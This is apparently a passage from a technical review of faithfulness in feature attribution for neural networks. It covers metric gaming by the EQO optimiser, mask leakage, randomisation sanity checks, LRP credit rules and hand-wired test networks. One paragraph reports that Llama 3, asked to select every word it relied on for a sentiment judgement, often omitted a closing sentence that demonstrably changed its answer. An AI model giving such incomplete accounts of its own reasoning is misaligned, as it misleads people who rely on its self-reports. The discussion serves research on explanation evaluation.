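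A second internal measurement compares activations directly. Zhang and McMillan recorded how far the activations in the final block differed from their clean values during the insertion test. On VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.619 for EQO, 1.173 for integrated gradients, and 0.573 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. This measure grows when activations become larger as well as when their pattern changes. Cosine similarity, which ignores size and compares only the pattern, supports the argument less. EQO scored 0.344, where 1 would be a perfect match, so its activations were closer to the clean pattern than those of integrated gradients, which scored 0.260. The order was the same on ResNet50, at 0.592 and 0.485.

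Integrated gradients had insertion areas of only 0.098 and 0.154, so there is no reason to suspect that they exploit the insertion metric. Their masked images probably change the activations because the network can't recognise what is in them. A changed activation pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of rerouting. The evidence is stronger when the output also stays high, as it does for EQO, and the usual channels are unnecessary for producing it.

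### Drawing a fireboat on a black canvas

Zhang and McMillan also tested EQO on a completely black image, a test they borrowed from FGVis, an earlier attribution method. For each network, they tried to use EQO to explain each of the 999 ImageNet categories other than the one the network already predicted for the black image. An attempt succeeded if the network's top prediction for the masked image was the category being explained.

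A black image contains no evidence for "fireboat", so an optimiser that only selects evidence should fail. EQO succeeded in 92.8% to 100% of attempts on five convolutional networks and in 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. It could do this because its filler was zero in the network's preprocessed scale, which is roughly mid-grey rather than black, so the mask could add grey anywhere on the image. The network responded to a pattern that the optimiser had drawn this way, not to evidence in the original image.

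The maps for real photographs also look more like drawings than highlighted objects. In a sample of 100 photographs, Zhang and McMillan found that EQO's top-ranked pixels were always scattered in fragments, and the largest connected piece contained only 2.4% of them on average. Together with the black-image result, these fragments suggest that much of the insertion score comes from where the mask puts its edges. The fragments alone don't prove that a map is unfaithful, since a network may well use scattered texture.

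### Holding the activations in place

ClipGrad is Zhang and McMillan's remedy. It leaves the insertion objective unchanged but filters the gradients at hidden layers while EQO trains. Let h be a unit's clean activation, h̃ its activation on the current masked image, and γ the gradient of the insertion loss at that unit. The strictest rule, value matching, is:

filtered gradient = 0 if the step would move h̃ further from h, and γ otherwise

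The rule follows from adding a second loss, |γ| × |h̃ − h|, which penalises departures from the clean activation h in proportion to |γ|, the size of the insertion loss's gradient for that unit. The slope of this second loss is +|γ| when h̃ is above h and −|γ| when h̃ is below. Adding that slope to γ gives 2γ if the two have the same sign and zero if they have opposite signs. The learning rate absorbs the factor of 2.

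Two looser versions block fewer changes. Inactivated binary matching only stops units that were off for the clean image from turning on. Activated value matching stops activations from falling below their clean values but lets them rise. In each cell of the table, the first number is for VGG16 and the second is for ResNet50.

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ρ (low is good) | Black-image success (low is good) |
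|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453, 0.563 | 0.102, 0.139 | 0.388, 0.433 | – |
| EQO without ClipGrad | 0.729, 0.849 | 0.185, 0.207 | 0.793, 0.822 | 94.7%, 97.1% |
| EQO with value matching | 0.512, 0.590 | 0.117, 0.121 | 0.360, 0.422 | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| EQO with inactivated binary matching | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.081, 0.093 | 0.423, 0.458 | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| EQO with activated value matching | 0.557, 0.601 | 0.080, 0.113 | 0.424, 0.413 | 95.2%, 0.1% |

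Value matching brings ρ back into the ordinary range and practically ends the drawing on black images. It also removes most of EQO's lead over Grad-CAM, leaving about a fifth of it on VGG16 and a tenth on ResNet50. The optimiser is otherwise the same, so the lost insertion score must have depended on pushing activations away from their clean values. Some of that score may still be legitimate, because value matching blocks harmless departures as well as harmful ones. Zhang and McMillan describe it as a proxy for the pathway.

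The damage seems to start early in the network. Applying value matching to only the first four layers of VGG16 gave a mean squared difference of 0.610 in the final block, fairly close to the 0.545 with every layer filtered. Applying it only from layer 16 onwards gave 0.717 and a lower insertion score. Once the early layers have departed from the clean computation, filtering the later ones does little to restore it.

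### Masks that carry the answer

Researchers knew before EQO that a mask can carry information of its own. The clearest cases come from explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and selects a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. If the prediction is correct, the features supposedly explain the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examined one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits. With a single pixel per image, L2X's predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A separate predictor that had never trained with the selector was correct 11.4% of the time on the same pixels, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

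The selector and predictor had learned a shared code. If the selector shows a pixel in one corner for every 3 and a pixel in another corner for every 7, the predictor can identify the digit from the pixel's position, even when the pixel is black background. The selector has already classified the image, and its choice of pixel conveys the result.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this into a definition. An explanation that selects a set of features S encodes the label y if the selection adds information about y beyond the values shown:

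P(y | values in S, and the explanation selected S) ≠ P(y | values in S)

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because c may be 0, in which case a is irrelevant. Someone who also knows that the explanation selected a can infer from the selection alone that c is 1, and raise the probability to 0.9.

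In the coin example, the omission is easy to miss because the feature shown does matter. Puli and colleagues give a similar medical example, taken from Jethani and colleagues. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, cardiac imaging is most informative about the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows only the relevant scan omits the blood test that determined which scan was relevant.

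ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, gives the coin explanation a perfect score, because once the coin that the label copied is removed, the other two carry no information about the label. Jethani and colleagues had proposed EVAL-X to catch encoding. It trains an independent predictor on randomly masked inputs and measures how well that predictor does from the selected values. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But if an explanation may show only one coin, EVAL-X still ranks the encoding explanation above one that always shows c, because c alone does not predict the label. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information in the selection, and with a large enough penalty it ranks every non-encoding explanation above any encoding one.

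One experiment applied STRIPE-X to explanations by the language model Llama 3. Each film review contained two adjectives, one for the writer's day and one for the film, and a closing sentence that either left them as they were or swapped them. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film and omitted the closing sentence. Yet changing the closing sentence changed which adjective the model selected, so that sentence had plainly affected the result.

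In *Hide&Seek*, a more recent attempt to prevent this, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace the problem to fixed baselines. Suppose ice cream sells only on days above 25 °C, and the selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day. The predictor can learn that 0 means warm. It then predicts sales perfectly, even though the explanation for warm days omits the only feature that mattered. Ellinson and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often jointly trained networks of this kind can misidentify the important features.

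Their remedy is to replace a hidden feature with a random draw from its values in the data, so that a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. This rules out leakage completely only if the draw also fits the features that remain visible, which is hard to arrange. They instead drew each feature independently and found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated columns. Photographs are probably harder, because independent draws for each pixel would produce static, in which a patch of real image is easy to spot. EQO's changing solid colours are an even weaker precaution, because the edges of the mask remain visible whatever the colour.

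Nor is leakage confined to selectors trained with a predictor. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the information that altered images x′ carry about the class C into parts, with M for the mask:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third corrects for overlap. If an attribution picks out a bird exactly and the test blacks out those pixels, a bird-shaped hole remains. A network retrained on such images, as in ROAR, can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole, so the accurate attribution gets a poor score. Rong and colleagues found significant leakage of information through mask shape for popular attribution methods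 on real data.

Leakage can also come from the choice of class to explain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if the method explains the true class, the top-scoring features can predict that class better than the full input does, because features that count against the class score low and drop out. Leakage also depends on the function the network learns. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested attributions on logical tasks with known answers. When the network had learned the task fully, many methods put no information into features that were always irrelevant, but few kept it out of features that can matter for other inputs but didn't for the one being explained. The exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, was especially troublesome.

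Unlike in these cases, the classifier that EQO attacks is frozen and has never trained with the mask, so the two can't have developed a shared code during training. The optimiser has to find shapes to which the network already responds. EQO's high scores therefore reflect the network as well as the explanation, since the network does classify those images as fireboats.

### Would more output tests be enough?

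Zhang and McMillan conclude that a faithful attribution must control the output, and must do so through the computation that produced the clean prediction. Defenders of external faithfulness have several good replies.

Grad-CAM, RISE and the other ordinary methods don't show the failure. They all have a ρ well below EQO's, even those near the top of the insertion ranking. EQO proves that a high insertion score can coexist with rerouting, but not that the published scores for ordinary methods are misleading.

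That reply becomes weaker as more methods optimise the tests directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image into about 64 regions and search for the combination that gives the highest output score. They treat insertion and deletion as the operational test of faithfulness and report a new state of the art. Their masks can only switch whole regions on or off, which rules out fine patterns, so rerouting should be harder than with EQO. But the output scores that guide the search can't show whether rerouting happened.

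The defender can also point out that tests on outputs detect the problem with EQO. EQO has the worst deletion area in the comparison on both ImageNet networks. On VGG16 it scores 0.185, against 0.102 for Grad-CAM. Its top-ranked pixels can produce the class by themselves, but removing them from the original image leaves much of the class score intact. The black-image test also uses only the network's final prediction, so the experiment meant to show the need to look inside the network includes two tests that detect the problem from outside.

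The deletion test exposes EQO partly because EQO does not optimise for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* already optimises both curves, and a map that did well on both would need a further test. The black-image test is harder to evade, but it tests the optimiser rather than the map for a particular photograph. It shows that EQO can create evidence, but not whether it did so in a particular explanation, such as one given to a rejected applicant.

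The defender's best reply may be that EQO wins by making images unlike anything in the network's training data. If external faithfulness counts only responses to the kinds of input the network trained on, as the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires, EQO's score doesn't count. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit with zero, blurred and solid-colour fillers, and accept that more natural replacements may limit it.

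*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, an example of a more careful optimiser. SEAMS fills hidden areas with a mixture of a blurred copy of the photograph and a heavily distorted one. It also crops, rotates and recolours the masked image at random during training, which should disrupt any delicate pattern that works only in one position. It penalises any difference from the original output, whether the score is too high or too low. The user can choose to preserve an internal representation instead of a class probability, and the resulting mask is often different. This option comes somewhat closer to internal faithfulness, but even when a late representation matches, the earlier layers may have computed it differently.

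Using familiar inputs does not fully solve the problem, however. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept the attributions the same but added a detector to the network. The detector recognises whether a text is an original review, the explanation's words alone, or the review without those words. The system sends original reviews to the ordinary classifier. If the text contains only the explanation's words, the system reports the predicted label with full confidence, and if those words are missing, it gives that label a confidence of zero.

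On film reviews, comprehensiveness for explanations based on attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on the original reviews stayed the same. For randomly highlighted words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the tested methods, had scored on the unmodified network. The detector was trained on masked reviews, so requiring that the network was trained on this kind of input would not exclude the result. The system's responses to masked reviews are unrelated to how it classifies whole ones. Someone has to build a system like this deliberately. Further output tests, such as removing different words, might expose it, and anyone who could inspect its structure would find the detector immediately.

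Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X. Their explanation method first classifies the whole review, then shows a word that by itself suggests the same label, even if that word describes the writer's day rather than the film. This result is compatible with the proof that encoding explanations can't achieve the best EVAL-X score, because the proof concerns log-probabilities, which also reward justified confidence, while Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, which requires only that the right label gets the highest probability.

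The internal measurements also have limitations, many of which Zhang and McMillan list. The pattern is least clear on the vision transformer, where they replaced the channel test with one that masks the image patches on which the clean prediction most depends. EQO kept 0.453 of its insertion score, compared with 0.397 with value matching. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, kept 0.467, and SLOC, another existing method, kept 0.462. By this test, EQO is no more detached from the original evidence than two methods that were not designed to exploit insertion. The case against EQO on the transformer therefore rests on the black-image test, which is an output test, and on activation similarity in the last attention layer. Value matching acts directly on that layer, so its good result there is unsurprising.

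The results also depend on how a channel is switched off, because setting it to zero can put the network in an unnatural state. Replacing channels with their average values instead sometimes gave a ρ above 1, as if the explanation worked better without the pathway.

Even with a perfect way of switching channels off, no obvious threshold would separate attributions that preserve the original computation from those that bypass it. Every mask changes the hidden layers, even the masks that follow the clean computation most closely. On VGG16, value matching had the highest cosine similarity of any method in the final block, at only 0.688. Zhang and McMillan say their measures rank methods but do not certify them, because no value of ρ marks where an attribution stops explaining the original prediction.

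They suggest that benchmarks pair insertion with ρ or the black-image test before anyone treats a high insertion score as evidence of faithfulness. The choice between the two can matter. On VGG16, EQO with activated value matching has an ordinary ρ of 0.424 but produces the requested class on a black image 95.2% of the time. It may be rerouting the computation in a way that ρ misses. Or it may use real evidence when a photograph contains some and create false evidence only when there is none, in which case its maps of real photographs could be sound.

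## What could it mean for a list of input scores to reflect internal computation?

Zhang and McMillan could detect rerouting because they recorded hidden channels as well as outputs. A feature attribution has no scores for hidden units, so saying that it reflects the network's internal computation requires specifying what kind of match is meant. There are at least four kinds, and the most demanding may be impossible for any list of input scores.

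| Reading | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight dependence | The scores depend on the learned weights | Scrambling weights that matter to the output leaves the scores unchanged |
| Credit routing | Credit for the output flows back through the units that produced it | Credit reaches a feature through a unit that was off or a connection that doesn't exist |
| Pathway preservation | Inputs altered according to the scores still work through the clean input's pathway | The altered input produces the output through other units |
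| Step matching | The explanation has intermediate steps that match the network's activations | A step has a different value from the activation it describes |

These requirements are not nested. A method can meet a demanding one and fail an easier one.

### Weight dependence

Whatever a network has learned is in its weights. If an attribution stays the same when random numbers replace those weights, it can't be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as images. They re-initialised a trained network's weights from the output layer down, one block at a time, and recomputed the attribution after each step. They also randomised single layers and left the rest as trained.

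They compared the old and new maps by the rank correlation between pixels, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual structure. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, and HOG compares the directions of their local edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network degraded, but guided backpropagation did not, on any network or dataset. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

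The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On a loan application, the sign shows whether a feature counted towards approval or refusal, so ignoring it hides a large change.

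In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the guided backpropagation code that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The bug had kept the maps identical even when early layers changed. The corrected maps still did not depend on the last layer. Sixt and colleagues also found this weakness in many other methods that pass credit backward by modified rules, and proved why it occurs for one of those rules.

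The z⁺ rule divides each unit's credit among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all use it. Passing credit through a layer under this rule multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries, and each multiplication blurs the credit a little more.

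Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its credit to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. An explanation of class A starts with all the credit on the left unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the right. One layer down, the splits are 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. After three layers, they are 0.504 to 0.496 and 0.496 to 0.504, so the explanations of two different classes are almost identical.

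Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the chain grows. A rank-one matrix produces the same pattern whatever credit enters it, and only the pattern's overall size can vary. The theorem describes a limit, so for a real network it shows that the influence of the last layers shrinks, not that it disappears. Little of that influence remained on VGG16, where Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ version of LRP to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. The two maps differed by a total of 0.000371 after scaling.

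For the other modified methods, the evidence is experimental. Sixt and colleagues started from different random credit assignments at a late layer and checked whether they led to the same pattern. Almost all the methods converged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, did not converge, because it lets positive and negative credit influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

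This is also a failure of external faithfulness. Removing the cat from a photograph should affect the cat score and the dog score differently, so the same map is unlikely to be accurate for both.

### How much does the randomisation test prove?

The randomisation test favours noisy attribution maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM is close to its minimum when two maps are statistically unrelated, so a method that ignored the network and drew new random scores each time would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which helps to explain why they do so well on the test. In the same paper, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on a test that involved blurring patches of the image and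 observing the output.

Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above, so a faithful attribution must give the patch a score of zero before and after randomisation. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the old ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar.

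Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues derive a formula which implies that if one unit is ten times as active as another and its new random weight is positive, the less active unit has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

Whether a method's maps differ between a trained network and a random one depends on the images as well as the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and looked different from the maps of a random network. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.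 When an image contains only one object, maps of trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One averages each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This made gradient methods look worse and hardly affected the modified backward methods. However, the largest gap between methods on VGG16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so this kind of noise accounts for a small part of the original differences.

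Their other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the scores become:

Score = (entropy after − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

Entropy here measures how evenly the scores spread over the bins of a histogram. This version needs no similarity measure, and it ranks guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. Neither repair is very dependable, since the original test and both new versions had reliabilities between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Even the entropy version did not always rank purely random scores last.

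Randomising all the weights changed the attributions from every method Hedström and colleagues tested, at least somewhat, so every method passes if attributions only have to depend on the weights in some way. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because guided backpropagation can depend on the early layers without depending on the last one, and full randomisation randomises the early layers too.

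Researchers still run the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but keeps HOG and a rank correlation of absolute scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. It randomises the last three layers of VGG16 and compares maps from the SplitLRP method before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, so the maps barely changed by these measures, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56.

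*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that feature attribution and several other interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, using standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. An attribution map may change completely when the weights change and still look equally convincing, so the paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

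Weight dependence is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Sarpong and Commey say. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the weights would give entirely new scores whenever the weights changed, but those scores would not explain the network's computation.

Weight dependence also does not separate internal from external faithfulness. LIME and KernelSHAP estimate scores by masking regions and recording the output, without looking inside the network. Yet in *Playing the network backward*, they correctly gave blank maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on any region.

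### Credit routing

LRP comes closer to describing a computation, because it retraces one. As it passes the output score backward, a conservation rule requires the credit in each layer to add up to the same total. For a linear layer, the basic rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and R is credit. The fraction is unit i's share of unit j's total input. The shares for each j add up to 1, so no credit is lost. A unit with zero activation gets no credit.

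Take a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), f = 3h₁ + h₂

At x = (2, 1), the activations are h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, and the output is 15. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 12 and 3 to the output, so they receive those amounts of credit. Each input contributes 2 to h₁, so each receives 6 of its 12 units of credit. For h₂, x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −1, so x₁ receives 4 units of credit and x₂ receives −1. The final scores are 10 for x₁ and 5 for x₂.

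| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| LRP with positive contributions only (z⁺) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Leave-one-out, baseline 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

LRP and leave-one-out disagree about x₁ because removing x₁ switches h₂ off. Without x₁, the sum inside h₂ would be −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. LRP gives x₁ the full 10 because it treats h₂ as active, as it was on the clean input. LRP describes how the network produced this output of 15, whereas leave-one-out describes what the network would do with a different input.

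So credit routing differs from external faithfulness, but it doesn't determine a single set of scores. A more general family of LRP rules weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. For the 3 points at h₂, the basic rule gives 4 and −1, z⁺ gives 3 and 0, and setting α to 2 and β to 1 gives 6 and −3. Each pair adds up to 3 and uses only units that were active. To argue that one pair reflects the computation better, we would have to explain how to divide credit between an input that raised a unit's value and one that lowered it.

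The z⁺ rule also shows that routing credit carefully at each layer can still produce a poor explanation. It conserves credit and sends none through inactive units, but Sixt and colleagues proved that it gradually loses the influence of the last layers.

Basic LRP avoids that failure because, in a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood), its scores equal each input multiplied by its gradient. In the example, both gradients are 5, so the scores are 5 × 2 = 10 and 5 × 1 = 5. Someone with no access to the hidden units could get the same scores by changing the inputs slightly and recording the output. So although basic LRP works through the hidden units, its scores for such a network contain no information about how those units produce the output. Rules that do depend on the wiring can give different scores to two networks with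 identical outputs, which many researchers consider a defect.

Keeping the credit from the intermediate layers preserves more information. Binder and colleagues used LRP to separate the credit that passed through a skip connection in ResNet-34 from the credit that passed through the layer beside it. After they randomised that layer, its part of the explanation changed greatly and the skip connection's part hardly changed, but the final map, which adds the two parts together, looked much the same.

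*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends methods such as guided backpropagation by arguing that their maps display the information a network uses and are not scores for the inputs. In one misclassified photograph of sunglasses, the maps showed the main features surviving from layer to layer, while the network overemphasised untypical details such as a prominent button. The maps may therefore be useful for debugging, but on this account they do a different job from a feature attribution.

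### Pathway preservation

The pathway experiment on EQO, the optimiser whose masks kept the output high without using the usual channels, suggests another requirement. If someone alters the input according to the scores, the network should keep using the units it used for the clean input.

Every mask changes some activations, so the requirement is about which units produce the output, not their exact values. If the network still assigns an altered input the same class after a researcher switches off the units that usually produce that output, that is evidence that the network is using a different pathway.

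This tests the altered input more directly than the scores. A program first has to choose a baseline and turn the scores into masks, and most such programs use only the order of the scores. In the two-unit example, the scores (10, 5) and (100, 1) would produce the same masks and so get the same verdict. Pathway preservation is best understood as an extra condition on external faithfulness. It can reject a high insertion score that the network reached through the wrong pathway, but meeting this condition doesn't make the list a description of the right pathway.

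### Step matching

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the strictest standard, explanatory faithfulness. They define it for an explanation in the form of an algorithm, which gives an intermediate value sᵢ for each layer i of the network. The explanation is faithful, over a chosen distribution of inputs, to the extent that these values closely match the network's activations hᵢ:

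sᵢ ≈ hᵢ for every layer i

The network with two hidden units shows how this differs from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs. For any input that leaves both units on, 3h₁ + h₂ simplifies to 5x₁ + 5x₂. The explanation "add the inputs and multiply by 5" predicts the output perfectly for all these inputs, so it is behaviourally faithful over them. But it replaces two units that do different things with a single sum. At (2, 1), that sum is 3, and the explanation never computes the 4 that the network computes at h₁.

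Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made of the computations it learned and the representations they work on. They call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation. They argue that each network has only one, though whether this is true is a hard question. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it matches the ur-explanation, and its stages must have identifiable locations in the network's layers.

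On a literal reading, no list of input scores can meet this standard if the network has hidden layers. The list (10, 5) has no sᵢ to compare with h₁ or h₂, and it would be the same if the network had just added the inputs and multiplied by 5. The list also describes only one input, while the definition requires an algorithm that gives the right intermediate values across a distribution of inputs.

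A list of input scores can reflect internal computation in a linear model with no hidden layers. Each score can be the product of a weight and an input, and the model calculates those products and adds them up, so the list contains the steps of the computation. This works only because the sum of the products directly gives the output. Deep networks do much more computation in between, which is why people want explanations of them.

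LRP's intermediate credits are a more promising reply. In the example, the hidden units have credits of 12 and 3 and activations of 4 and 3. Credits and activations are different quantities, but dividing each credit by the unit's output weight recovers the activation. A record of every layer's credits for every input would match the network very well. But it would not compress the network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to compress what they describe so that a person can understand how the network generalises. Also, only the intermediate credits match the network, not the list of input scores.

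The best defence is to treat the scores as a summary of a faithful explanation. Someone who knew the whole mechanism could work out how much each input contributed, and an attribution would be faithful if it agreed with their answer. This seems reasonable, but it requires a rule for turning a mechanism into a summary. The scores (10, 5) and (9, 6) are both correct summaries of the same two hidden units, under different rules. Knowing the mechanism therefore doesn't resolve the dispute about how to share credit.

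It doesn't help to relax the matching of layers either. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are the right units to compare, because one meaningful step may span several layers and the depth of a network is partly a design choice. They propose compositional faithfulness, which requires the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, to within a tolerance ε:

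distance(component, its reconstruction from the explanation) ≤ ε

The explainer can choose components that are more meaningful than layers, but a list of input scores describes no components, so it still can't be used to reconstruct them. Gauderis and colleagues observe that explanations of individual predictions typically aim for behavioural faithfulness anyway.

Failing to match the network's steps is therefore a limitation of any list of input scores, not of a particular method. Anyone who rejects integrated gradients for this reason would also have to reject LRP, Grad-CAM and every other feature attribution.

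### Testing on networks whose wiring is known

Nobody has a list of correct scores to check against for an ordinary trained network. Training a network on artificial data doesn't fully solve this, because the network may not learn the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution that correctly ignored the centre would have looked wrong if judged by the intended rule.

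They therefore set a network's weights by hand to name the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. A separate group of units detects each colour, firing only when the red, green and blue values all match, and later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Its last step converts the counts into probabilities, so pixels of the target colour raise the answer's probability and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

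An attribution passes if its F₁ score is at least 0.5. This score combines how much of the attribution falls on the relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covers. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with all three colour values at 20, and failed when it was black. Attributions made by covering patches of the image showed the same pattern. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, highlighted the relevant pixels but often mixed up those that counted for the answer with those that counted against it. Grad-CAM passed when the test considered only pixels that counted for the answer and allowed for the blurriness of its maps.

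These results are useful for understanding baselines and signs, but they are weaker evidence about internal faithfulness than the hand-built network might suggest. *AttributionLab* justifies its list of relevant pixels by showing that adding any of them to the background, or removing it, changes the output, and that each has an equal effect, so its definition of relevance is external. The list doesn't include the colour detectors or counting layers, so an attribution with the right pixels gets a perfect score whatever it implies about those parts of the network.

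Zhang and colleagues also built a second version of the network, which comes closer to testing pathways. They added redundant channels that are inactive on normal images but turn on for any unfamiliar colour, and connected these channels at random to the counting layers. They then ranked the attribution methods by how well they agreed with the known relevant pixels, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three removal tests. One of these tests, Sensitivity-N, checks whether the total score of a removed set of inputs predicts the change in output.

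| Removal test | Rank correlation without redundant channels | With redundant channels |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the extra channels, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. An altered image can change the output through units that played no part in the original prediction, and we know this happens here because the wiring is known. But even without those channels, the insertion ranking agreed only moderately with the correct one, possibly because several methods had overlapping insertion curves. The comparison is also between removal with a bad filler and removal with the right one. The failure is internal, but an evaluator could avoid it by using the true background colour.

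Rao, Böhle and Schiele's *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* instead controls the wiring of trained networks. Its test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passes each one separately through the convolutional layers and gives each its own classifier. The classifier for the top-left photograph has no connection to the other three, so any credit an attribution gives them for its output is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. An attribution's score is the share of its positive credit that falls in the correct quarter.

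In an ordinary grid, the whole image passes through one network, so a second dog in the corner may raise the score for the first dog, and highlighting it could be correct. If the connections from that corner to the score are cut, the second dog can't affect the score, so highlighting it would be wrong.

Across 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph can't change the output. Grad-CAM gave credit to a disconnected photograph of a similar object, because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations and so can't separate the object the classifier used from the one it didn't. RISE, which masks many regions at random,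 gave noisy results in about half the cases, because pixels that happened to share a mask with useful ones also got credit.

Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test but does almost perfectly on DiFull, while Grad-CAM does the reverse. DiFull detects credit that crosses a missing connection but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, can't evaluate how a method distributes credit within the connected photograph. Guided backpropagation can therefore pass DiFull with a map that mostly shows edges, as long as they are in the correct quarter.

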